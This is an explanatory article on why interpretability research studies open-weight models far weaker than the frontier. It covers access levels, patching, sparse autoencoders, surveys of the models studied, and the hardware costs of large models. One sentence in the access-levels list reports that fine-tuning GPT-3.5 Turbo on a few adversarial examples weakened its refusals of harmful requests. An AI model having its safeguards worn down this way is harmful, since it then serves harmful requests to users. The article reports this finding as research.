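# Does interpretability research lag behind the most capable AI models? Open weights, closed weights and what can be studied

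## What interpretability research needs from a model

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs. Today it mainly studies large language models, which are neural networks that read text and predict what comes next. Developers choose a network's design and training method, but training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and in almost all cases nobody knows what procedures those numbers carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover those procedures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a demanding standard, under which researchers understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

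Most interpretability research studies the inside of a model, which the companies that build the most capable models (frontier models) usually keep private. These companies let customers send text to the model and receive text back. Outside researchers therefore use models that anyone can download, which tend to be less capable. How much this holds the research back depends first on what an interpretability experiment uses.

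### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these vectors. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. They stay the same for every input and, together with the model's code, determine everything it computes from that input. Activations are the numbers that the model computes while turning an input into an output. They differ from one prompt to the next and are lost unless someone saves them. The vector of activations at one layer and one token position is often called a hidden state. A gradient is the rate at which some quantity, such as the probability of the word "Paris", would change if a particular weight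 or activation changed slightly.

Researchers read an activation by saving a copy of it while the model runs. They change one by overwriting it during the run, so that the later layers compute from the new value. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *NNsight and NDIF*, a paper on software and shared hardware for such experiments. They feed the prompt "The truth is the" to Llama-3.1-8B, a downloadable model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, and set three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention doesn't change the weights, so the next run without it is normal.

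### Activation patching, step by step

Setting neurons to a chosen number shows that they matter, but the number itself is arbitrary. Activation patching takes the new value from another run of the same model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues print the code for one example, again on Llama-3.1-8B, with two prompts:

- "The Colosseum is located in the city of"
- "The Louvre is located in the city of"

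The model normally completes the Louvre prompt with "Paris". The code runs both prompts and, at the output of the sixth layer, copies the hidden state at the last token of "Colosseum" over the hidden state at the last token of "Louvre". The remaining layers then process the Louvre prompt as usual, and the most probable next token is "Rome".

The input still contains the word "Louvre", and the experiment replaced a single vector at a single position. So at that depth the vector carries enough information about the building to determine which city the model names. The finding is causal because the researcher changed one thing and the answer changed with it. It is also narrow, because the example is a code demonstration on one pair of prompts, and patching only detects what differs between them. Sharkey and colleagues make this point with a similar pair about the capitals of Italy and France.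 The patch locates what separates "Rome" from "Paris", but it does not show how the model determines that the answer should be a city.

The experiment's copying and overwriting both take place between layers, so someone who can only send prompts and read replies can do neither.

### What the main methods require

Patching is one of four methods that recur in this literature, and they differ in what they need.

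- Probing trains a small classifier to predict a concept from activations, so it needs readable activations and a set of labelled inputs.
- Patching needs activations that the researcher can both read and overwrite during a run.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features that people can try to interpret. Training it takes a large supply of activations, and testing it means writing its reconstructions back into the model.
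- Circuit analysis looks for the components and connections that together carry out one task, which means patching a great many components or using gradients to estimate what the patches would do.

The gradient shortcut, attribution patching, is simple to state. Let *m* be the quantity of interest, such as the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris", let *a* be an activation in the original run and *a\** its value in the other run. Then

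*m*(*a\**) − *m*(*a*) ≈ (*a\** − *a*) · ∂*m*/∂*a*

Patching a model directly typically takes one pass through it for each component tested. Researchers can instead use gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once, but only to first order, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether this approximation is good enough.

The methods also differ in what they can establish. A probe can show that a model's activations correlate with a concept, but patching is needed to test whether the model uses that information.

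The four require activations and gradients, which a developer could in principle supply from its own machines without sharing a copy of the weights. But researchers need the weights themselves to study how they compute the structure found in activations. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has paid little attention to this question. They point out that activations pass through a model's mechanisms, while the weights and the rest of the architecture implement those mechanisms.

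Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers need only the model's text output to study it. But Sharkey and colleagues cite several experiments in which the written reasoning did not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer, so reading it cannot replace studying the model's internals.

### Levels of access

Access to a model comes in degrees. From shallowest to deepest:

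1. Text output. The researcher sends a prompt and reads the reply. Even here the route matters: a programming interface (API) usually allows more control than a website. Researchers who tested GPT-4's mathematics through the ChatGPT website could neither set the randomness of its answers nor find out exactly which version they were testing.
2. Log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The API also returns how probable the model considered its top candidates for the next token. This gives a finer measure of behaviour, and it leaks a little about the inside: analysts can work back from log-probabilities to details such as the width of the hidden layers.
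3. Fine-tuning. The researcher uploads examples, and the developer trains a copy of the model on them. One group used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of adversarial examples and weakened its refusals of harmful requests. The API let them measure the damage but gave no view of what had changed inside.
4. Activations and gradients. The developer still runs the model, but returns internal values and, ideally, accepts changes to them. All four methods above become possible here.
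5. Full weights. The researcher runs the model on hardware of their own choosing, edits or retrains it at will, and keeps the same version for as long as they like.

The list is ordered by depth of access, but a developer can offer fine-tuning without log-probabilities, or the reverse. Papers often group these kinds of access into black-box (inputs and outputs only), white-box (the internals) and grey-box (something in between). They use the terms black-box and white-box fairly consistently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as queries and outputs without access to the internals, and calls it typical of most current third-party evaluations.

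Grey-box access, which falls between black-box and white-box access, has no agreed definition. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), it can include log-probabilities and even some hidden activations. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses the term for an interface that returns the probability of an output as well as the output itself. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to server logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but not to model internals. An investigator with only this last kind of access could not run a probe, so it is safer to specify what is provided than to call the access "grey-box".

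Even when a model's weights can be downloaded, researchers may not be able to run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish the release of a model from practical access to it. They estimate that running the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 takes at least eight high-end graphics processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more.

### Open weights and open source

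An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but that term should mean more. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) adopts a definition under which an open-source model also comes with its code, adequate documentation of its training data, and a licence that lets anyone study, modify and share it. Most well-known open models don't meet this definition, because their developers publish the weights and the code needed to run them but withhold the training code and the data.

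Access to the training data hardly matters for patching, but it matters a great deal for questions about where a mechanism came from, because a researcher who cannot see the data cannot trace a behaviour back to it. The BLOOM and OLMo model families come with open, documented data. Sharkey and colleagues want the field to settle on a few standard models for close study, as biologists settled on the fruit fly. Their wish list includes open training data, a repeatable training process, and several copies trained from different random starting points, none of which downloadable weights alone provide.

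### What researchers do with open and closed models

Miller and colleagues, at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, set out to measure what access to weights makes possible in practice, and published their results in October 2025. They chose eight families of open-weight models, mainly by downloads and by appearances on a public leaderboard: GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3 and two generations of Alibaba's Qwen. For each family they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. That gave 557 papers, published between 2019 and 2024, of which 258 used a model in a way that needed its weights. (Some papers appear under more than one family; without the duplicates the figures are 516 and 242.)

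For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3, both closed models. Of these, 129 used the models, all by prompting. Because OpenAI also sold fine-tuning, they searched for papers that had used it and found eight, all on GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. This brought the closed-model sample to 137.

From the two samples they drew up eight kinds of use:

| Kind of use | Share of the 258 papers | Needs weights? |
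|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a task or domain | 67% | Mostly |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | Mostly |
| Compressing the model | 27% | Yes |
| Other modifications | 16% | Yes |
| Continued pretraining on large new datasets | 8% | Yes |
| Combining models or parts of models | 8% | Yes |
| Benchmarking hardware | 1% | Yes |
| Prompting | Not counted | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.

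Interpretability falls under examining internals, and the "mostly" in that row is too generous. Miller and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning API as their reference point for closed models. As of June 2025, it reported training loss, validation loss and token accuracy during training, but no activations. An outsider using that API was therefore no better able to do mechanistic interpretability than one who could only prompt the model.

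The study found that 258 of 557 papers needed weights, but this does not mean that 46% of research on open models needs them, because the team discarded papers that merely mentioned a model or only prompted one. The sample leans towards older, much-cited work. It also leaves out models that researchers value for their open data or saved training stages if those models are not popular downloads, so it probably misses some interpretability papers in particular. The difference between the two samples is large enough to hold despite these limits.

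Prompting cannot show which computation produced an answer, but it can still support serious research. One of the closed-model papers measured how well models judge their own certainty, and its prompting technique did not do significantly worse than methods with full access to the internals. The paper did note, however, that access to the model's raw output scores would have eased some of its restrictions.

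### The distance from the frontier

Miller and colleagues remark that state-of-the-art language models have been closed since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. An outsider who wants to look inside a model must therefore start from the best open one, and may well pick something smaller. This splits the distance between the frontier and a studied model into two parts. On any one measure of capability and at a given date, let *C* be the score of the best closed-weight model released so far, *O* that of the best open-weight model, and *S* that of the model a paper studies. Then

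*C* − *S* = (*C* − *O*) + (*O* − *S*)

The open–closed gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open one, and the study gap is the difference between the best open model and the one a paper studies. With hypothetical scores of 90, 80 and 45 for these three models, the studied model is 45 points behind the frontier. Of those points, 10 are due to withheld weights and 35 to the researchers studying a weaker model than they could have downloaded.

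This split is useful because different people control the two parts. Interpretability researchers can do little about the open–closed gap, which depends on what developers build and release. The study gap depends on the researchers' own hardware, tools and preferences, and they could narrow it without anyone's permission. The sum also covers research inside the companies. When a developer's own team studies its best closed model, *S* equals *C*, so the study gap is negative and cancels the open–closed gap.

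Developers also have models that they have not released to anyone. These can be more capable than anything in *C*, and outsiders usually have no scores for them, so neither gap includes them.

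## How far behind the frontier the studied models are

In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured this distance by going through the interpretability literature and recording which model each paper studied. The survey was part of the paper that introduced their software and shared hardware for running experiments on very large models. They had a stake in the result, since such a service is only worth building if researchers aren't already running these experiments easily. But they describe their method in enough detail for others to check, and they supplied the data and code with the paper.

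### The survey of 184 papers

They began with the 411 works that Ferrando and colleagues cited in a 2024 review of interpretability research. They dropped surveys, tutorials, descriptions of software libraries, model cards (documents that developers publish about a model) and anything else without experiments on a model. They also dropped papers from before 2019 and papers that experimented only on closed-weight models, custom models, or architectures other than the transformer, the design behind most current language models. That left 184 papers on the internals of open-weight transformers.

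They recorded one model from each paper, the largest by parameter count. (Parameters are a model's weights, so an "8B" model has about 8 billion of them.) They then looked up that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The scores came mainly from an archived leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models. They filled some gaps with scores from a second leaderboard, from Papers with Code, and took the average when both had one.

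Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses at the rest. Its expected score is then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

A score of 40% corresponds to knowing one answer in five, and a score of 70% to knowing three in five. Real models don't divide questions into known and unknown this neatly, but the formula shows roughly how weak a model at 40% is.

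In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, when Meta released its first Llama models, the largest model studied scored below 40%. Only a few papers studied models that scored 70% or above. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues accept that an earlier shortage of capable open models caused part of the lag, but most researchers kept using weak models after the shortage ended. A plot of the studied models against the leading open and closed models of each date showed the studied models far below the best open ones, which were in turn below the best closed ones.

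They also compared model sizes. For each period, they used data from the research organisation Epoch AI to find the median parameter count of newly released open language models, then divided it by the median for the models in the surveyed papers. The ratio rose from 2.7 in 2019–2020 to 10.3 in 2024. It can rise even when researchers move to larger models, if developers do so faster.

### Which way the design pushes the result

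The survey leaves out papers that study only closed models, so it misses developers' research on their own closed systems, such as Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Including that work would make the lag look smaller. The survey therefore measures how far research on open models trails the frontier, and its figures don't apply to the field as a whole.

Excluding custom models has the opposite effect, because researchers who build a model for an experiment usually build a tiny one. The language models in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), for instance, have between 4.2 and 9.8 million parameters and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. Leaving such papers out is reasonable, since these models aren't meant to compete with commercial ones, but it means the survey doesn't show how much interpretability research is done without a working language model.

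Recording only the largest model in each paper mostly understates the lag, because researchers often do the detailed work on a small model and then run a check on a bigger one. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and on Pythia 6.9B, then extends the experiments to Llama 3.1 8B. The survey's rule would count only Llama. Occasionally the rule overstates the lag. If a paper covers an old 20B model and a new 8B one, the survey records the old model even if the new one scores higher.

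Some models had no MMLU score on either leaderboard. Most of these resemble BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that fills in missing words instead of writing text. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave each unscored model the score of the scored model closest to it in size. BERT-style models are small, and small models of that period score close to guessing, so nearly any sensible estimate would place them under 40%. The interpolated scores can't be used to compare weak models with each other, but they are very unlikely to have changed the 60.6% figure much.

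A bigger weakness is that MMLU barely separates models near the bottom of its scale. A model with 100 million parameters and one with 2 billion can both score about 25%, although the larger one writes much better text. However weak the studied model is, its measured distance from the best open model can't exceed the best open model's score minus about 25 points. This shrinks the measured study gap for low-scoring models, which make up most of those studied.

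Publication delays bias the figures in the other direction. A paper published in March 2023 probably reports experiments from 2022, before any Llama model was available, yet it counts among the papers since February 2023. The size ratio has the same problem, because it compares the models in one year's papers with the models released that year. Allowing six months or a year between choosing a model and publishing would shrink both figures.

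The size ratio also depends on which releases Epoch AI's data cover. People upload many small, obscure models, and a catalogue that leaves them out has a higher median. The ratio compares typical model sizes on each side, not the best models, so it does not measure how far the studied models are behind the frontier.

All the papers come from a single review, and the effect of this on the measured lag is unclear. A review of methods cites the papers that introduced them, and researchers tend to try new methods on small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that researchers mainly validate sparse autoencoders on models of roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters before scaling up. This would make the sample exaggerate the lag. But reviews also favour well-known groups, who tend to have more hardware than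 the average author, and that would hide some of the lag. It would take a second sample to tell which effect is larger.

Despite these problems, the main finding still holds. Most outside researchers in the sample worked on models far weaker than ones they could have downloaded, and correcting for publication delay is unlikely to close so large a gap. The exact numbers are less reliable. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the 60.6% without the number of papers behind it, so readers can't calculate its margin of error, and the trend from 2.7 to 10.3 is based on parameter counts, which have become a poor guide to capability.

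### Counts since 2024

The survey's sample of 184 papers ends in 2024, and the literature has grown a great deal since then. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences. The number with "language model" among their extracted keywords rose from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025. Only some of these papers concern interpretability, but the survey's sample cannot represent what researchers do now.

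*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) gives a more recent count, though only for research on syntax. It reviews 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformer language models, up to a cut-off of 31 July 2025, and records which model each of their 3,074 results is about. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results. BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT, all from 2018 or 2019, together account for 62%.

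The count is cumulative and the number of articles per year peaked in 2022, so the years when BERT was new weigh heavily and the total doesn't show which models were being studied in 2025. In later articles, most of the models generate text from left to right, as GPT-2 and today's chatbots do. The review also includes studies that only tested models' outputs, and Graichen and colleagues class 140 of the 337 articles as mechanistic. They recorded the names and types of the models but not their capability. Linguists have long studied syntax and took up BERT early, so there's little reason to expect the same models to dominate work on other topics, such as deception.

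General reviews of interpretability have mostly not measured how far the studied models are behind the frontier. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) counted publications that matched various search phrases. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) records the scale of the models tested in its sources, but is organised by method.

Barez and colleagues judge that most of the evidence about how different sparse autoencoders perform comes from the Llama and Gemma families (Gemma is Google's line of open models), and that nobody has established that it holds for others. They call a model small below 1 billion parameters, medium from 1 to 10 billion, and large above 10 billion. Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open model when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues did their survey, has about forty times as many parameters as the threshold for "large".

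This evidence doesn't establish whether the lag has grown or shrunk since 2024. The survey's figures are two years old, so anyone who quotes them should give the date.

### Some papers from 2026

Individual papers can at least show that the pattern persists. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studies why language models fail to count letters. Models given prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" scored close to the 33% expected from random choice among three answers. Probes showed that the early and middle layers often encode the right count. Activation patching then pointed to components in the last layers that suppress the right answer.

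Datta and colleagues ran these experiments on Qwen2.5 at 3B and 7B, Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with and without instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests. One graphics card with 48 GB of memory was enough. The models are all small and came out in 2024, so they were well over a year old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The paper concludes that scaling does not fix the problem, but this claim is safer if limited to models between 2B and 9B, because the largest model tested is 4.5 times the size of the smallest and both would count as medium in the classes of Barez and colleagues.

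*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) studies what models can report about their own computation. It tests nine models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, which has 14.66 billion parameters. The models come from seven laboratories with separate training pipelines, so that a result they all share can't come from one company's training. Even so, the paper limits its conclusion to the models measured.

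These papers were chosen because they state their model sizes clearly, and they are not a representative sample. Other papers from the same period study much larger open models. The examples show that new research on models under 15B parameters still appears, but not how common it is.

### Why parameter count has become a poor measure

All these comparisons use parameter counts, which was defensible for older models. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The four shared a design and training data, so size was almost the only difference between them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says parameter count still matters because it relates strongly to the quality of a model's output, though with exceptions, and directly determines how much computing power the model needs.

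Mixture-of-experts models have made even the second relation ambiguous. Such a model contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component that sends each token to only a few of them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested Beam, among other models. Reflection AI released Beam with open weights in October 2026. It has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. Hosting it requires memory for all 501 billion, but the arithmetic per token is closer to that of a 23B model. If the 2024 survey's size comparison included a paper on Beam, the paper's entry would differ by a factor of about 22 depending on whether total or active parameters were counted, which is more than the whole rise from 2.7 to 10.3.

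Neither number measures the model's capability. Developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation), which makes it stronger than its size suggests. Better training data and methods also mean that a new model often beats an older one several times larger. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest Yi-34B and Qwen 2 72B as smaller but still capable models that could narrow the gap, though they note that both fall short of Llama 3.1 405B.

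Many recent models can also use more or less computation to reason before they answer, so the same weights perform at different levels. Total and active parameter counts don't reflect how much computation is used this way.

Size is still somewhat informative. *True (VIS) Lies* (2026) tests 15 open models on recognising misleading charts, and the larger ones tended to do better. But the meanings of "small" and "large" now vary between papers. This study counts models with up to 33 billion total parameters as small, so a 30B model would be small here but large in the survey by Barez and colleagues. The study needed only the models' outputs, which are far easier to obtain from a huge model than its activations.

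### What a repeat of the survey should record

A new count would be most useful if it recorded, for each paper:

- every model studied, with its exact version and release date, and which experiments ran on which model, so that a brief check on a large model doesn't stand for the whole paper
- total and active parameters in separate columns, as *True (VIS) Lies* lists them
- the numerical precision, because researchers often round the weights to fit a model into memory, which slightly changes the activations they are studying
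- the reasoning setting, and whether the model had instruction tuning
- a capability score that still separates models at both ends, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number
- the best open and best closed model available when the experiments began, which gives the study gap and the open–closed gap for each paper
- whether the authors worked for the model's developer, so that in-house studies of closed models can go into the count and readers can still separate them out.

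Precision and reasoning settings affect what counts as one model. The study of bias in pain management lists 24 configurations of 17 models. Two of those 17 use the same Gemma 3 12B weights, one rounded to 4 bits and run on a local machine, the other run at 16 bits through an API.

Choosing the papers is the harder problem. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that searching for "mechanistic interpretability" also returns work from biology and physics, where researchers explain things by mechanisms too. Adding "neural networks" to the search loses papers whose authors don't use the label. Much of the field's work appears on blogs and forums that academic databases don't index. A random sample of conference papers and preprints, sorted by hand according to whether the authors examined a model's internals, wouldn't depend on a search phrase or one review's bibliography. The blogs and forums would still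 need a separate search.

The work involved is manageable. Graichen and colleagues recorded 32 variables for each of their 337 articles, 28 entirely by hand and four with help from an AI system. They published the database, which includes the model names. Somebody could add each model's release date and capability score and calculate the study gap for syntax research, year by year, without reopening the articles.

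## Why researchers study small models when larger ones can be downloaded

Anyone can download a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for free, but running it requires enough graphics processors (GPUs) to hold its weights in memory, which means dozens of GPUs for the largest models.

### The memory a model needs

Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so the weights alone need 2 GB of memory per billion parameters. Nvidia's A100 and H100, both common in research clusters, come with 80 GB.

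| Parameters | Memory for the weights | Fewest 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 25 |

In practice the numbers are higher, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. *Llama 3.1 405B*, a guide to running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, adds 123 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. This raises the minimum to 12 H100s, and the guide's setup has 16 to leave some room. Solaiman and colleagues' estimate of eight processors holds only if the processors have more memory or the weights are rounded to fewer bits.

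Interpretability experiments take more memory than running the model alone. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and its activation vectors each contain 8,192 numbers, so saving one vector per layer takes about 1.3 MB per token, or 13 GB for ten thousand tokens. Gradients take more memory because computing them requires storing many intermediate values from every layer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider models of up to 70 billion parameters feasible for a laboratory with 80 GB GPUs, but say that complexity rises sharply beyond that size.

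Mixture-of-experts models such as Beam save arithmetic but not memory, because different tokens use different experts. In DeepSeek-V3, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes it, the component that assigns tokens to experts, called the router, picks 8 of 256 for each token, and some shared experts process every token. The next token may need a different eight. If the router chose evenly and independently, the share of a layer's experts still unused after *t* tokens would be

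(1 − 8/256)^*t*

which is about 4% after 100 tokens. Real routers favour certain experts for certain content, so the true share is higher, but even a short text draws on far more than eight. The computer has to keep all of them in GPU memory or copy them in from slower storage while the model runs.

Storage needs can also grow much faster than computation. According to a news digest reposted by XAGI Labs, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI increased the total number of parameters from 355 billion in GLM-4.5 to 744 billion in GLM-5, while the number active for each token rose only from 32 to 40 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, storing GLM-5 takes at least 19 of the 80 GB cards.

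### Training data for a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector *x* of width *d*, computes *n* feature values *z* from it, with *n* usually much larger than *d*, and rebuilds the vector from those features. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) uses a standard form:

*z* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*), *x̂* = *W*₂*z*

Training adjusts the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the vector *b* to minimise

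‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstructions, and the other penalises using many features at once. The constant *λ* sets the balance between them.

The training data are activations, and they are enormous compared with the text that produces them. A billion tokens of English is about 4 GB of text. At width 8,192 and two bytes per number, the activations from a single layer come to

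10⁹ × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 16 TB

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) trained autoencoders on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Each autoencoder was trained on activations from about 3.2 billion tokens. The researchers saved all the activations before training so that every batch would mix many sources. They kept only 512 activations from any one text, so they had to run the model on about six million texts. One layer's activations take up about 13 TB, even though this model's vectors are only 2,048 numbers wide.

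The autoencoder is also large. With 1,048,576 features, its two matrices contain about 4.3 billion parameters, more than the model uses to process a token.

Researchers can run the model during training instead of storing its activations in advance. They keep a few million activations in a buffer to shuffle them and discard each batch after use. However, the model then occupies GPU memory throughout training, and researchers must run it again for each new autoencoder. Storage is therefore more attractive to people who train many autoencoders on one layer. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares several designs, all trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B with activations from 500 million tokens. Storing those activations would take about 4 TB.

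### Experiments on a model in pieces

Even with enough GPUs, a laboratory has to make its experiment work on a model too large for any one of them. Often each GPU holds a slice of every weight matrix. An activation may then exist only as partial results on several GPUs, and the code that patches it has to gather the parts, make the change and send the result back before the next layer starts. If the GPUs hold different layers instead, the code has to run on the machine that has the layer being patched.

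Rounding the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model to 4 bits each reduces them to 35 GB, which fits on one GPU. But the rounded model's activations differ slightly from the original's, and some compressed formats need special code to compute gradients.

The usual software for running large models doesn't help much either. The guide to Llama 3.1 405B uses vLLM, a program designed to serve replies quickly to many users. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues noted in 2024 that vLLM and similar programs let users send prompts and read outputs but not inspect or change the model's internals. Researchers who had the weights on their own hardware could therefore still have only black-box access unless they wrote the missing code themselves.

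### Sharing a loaded model: NNsight and NDIF

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built two systems to take over this work. NNsight is a free Python library for describing experiments, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that runs them on large models. An experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, that says which activations to read or overwrite. Nothing runs yet.
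2. NNsight turns the code into an intervention graph, a record of each operation and the points where it connects to the model's own computation.
3. The library sends the graph to the NDIF server, which already has the model in memory.
4. Each GPU holding part of the model receives the whole graph, and the server carries out the researcher's operations while the model processes the prompt.
5. The server returns the values that the researcher marked for saving.

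In the Louvre and Colosseum experiment, for example, the server could do the copying and send back only the change in the model's preference for "Rome". The graph can't contain loops, so an experiment can copy layer 5 into layer 40 but can't overwrite layer 5 with something computed from layer 40 in the same run.

This design also lets many people safely share one copy of a model, because the graph describes temporary changes that don't alter the original. Garçon, an internal Anthropic system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare with their own, lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each researcher needs a separate copy of the model.

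They tested the time savings on OPT, a family of Meta models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On a local machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF avoided this loading time but added a roughly constant communication delay. It was faster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more, though someone who keeps a model loaded all day would gain less.

NDIF is better suited to patching than to training autoencoders on downloaded activations. One of the team's test networks carried about 60 MB per second, and at that speed downloading 16 TB of activations would take about three days. Researchers can also use NNsight to write a training loop that runs on the server, but a long one ties up GPUs that other people want to use.

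As of April 2026, NDIF's *Get Started* page offered free access to several sizes of Llama 3.1 and to DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also showed gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. According to that page, users could load other models on demand, including checkpoints (copies saved during training). An unofficial copy of the homepage from June 2026, *Cracking open AI's black box*, marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm". Presumably the warm models aren't always loaded.

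The same copy lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four smaller A40s each. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois that houses them, gives 141 GB of memory per H200, so the largest machine has 1,128 GB. That's enough for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per parameter or DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits, but not for both at once, or for a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits.

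NDIF's *The Fabric* also restricts the computing service to researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator. The service doesn't offer closed models. The two largest models on its list date from July 2024 and January 2025, so even a service built to close the gap between the models researchers can download and the ones they study is behind the best open models.

A European pilot ran into the practical problems. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 researchers tried a server in Ansbach, Germany, for about six weeks. The server had eight 48 GB GPUs and ran NDIF's software. The largest model they used heavily was a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Three GPUs could just hold its weights, but the team assigned it five, and other models couldn't use the spare memory. Splitting a model across several GPUs occasionally caused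 crashes, and users waited a long time to download activations. Still, users rated the system 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, and requests rose to more than 700 on one day.

### Tools and dictionaries that already exist

A researcher who picks a well-studied model can often start the same afternoon. TransformerLens, a library from 2022, converts the weights of many GPT-style models into one standard format, so code written for one usually runs on another. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, loading took about 21 seconds with TransformerLens, probably because of this conversion, and 5 to 6 seconds with three other libraries. Patching took about a third of a second with all four. But someone has to add support for each new architecture, and the library is designed to run models on the researcher's own hardware.

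Trained dictionaries, meaning finished sparse autoencoders with their features, are an even stronger reason to study small models. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection for its Gemma 2 models, and in 2025 it released a successor for Gemma 3. Llama Scope covers Llama-3.1-8B, OpenAI released dictionaries for GPT-2 small, and other groups have made some for Qwen models. Each dictionary fits only the model and layer it was trained on, so anyone who moves to a newer model without dictionaries has to collect terabytes of activations again.

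*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists 16 studies that attach plain-language descriptions to neurons, features, attention heads or circuits. Several reuse Gemma Scope, Llama Scope or OpenAI's dictionaries, and none of the models named as objects of study has more than 9 billion parameters. Yet in 13 of the 16, a closed model such as GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the descriptions. Researchers could use far more capable models for this task than the ones they studied because it requires only text output.

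### The scientific case for small models

Besides being convenient, small models are better for studying some questions. The clearest case is research on how a mechanism develops during training. Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All sizes were trained on their data in the same order, and each has 154 public checkpoints. Researchers can find the point in training at which an ability appears, look up the data the model had just been trained on, and compare the same point in a larger model. All the checkpoints of the 12B model take about 3.7 TB at 16 bits. The same number of checkpoints for a trillion-parameter model would take 308 TB, even if a developer were willing to publish them.

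The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI also have public checkpoints, and now reach 32 billion parameters. Their open training data are also useful for studying other models. *SAE Interprets MoE*, for example, studied a Qwen model but collected its activations on text from the Olmo 3 training data.

Researchers can also test small models exhaustively. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, and a researcher can test all 10,296 pairs of them. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads, which make about 130 million pairs, and each run needs over 3,000 times as much computation. Researchers therefore have to choose which components of the large model to examine, and may pick the ones that fit their hypothesis.

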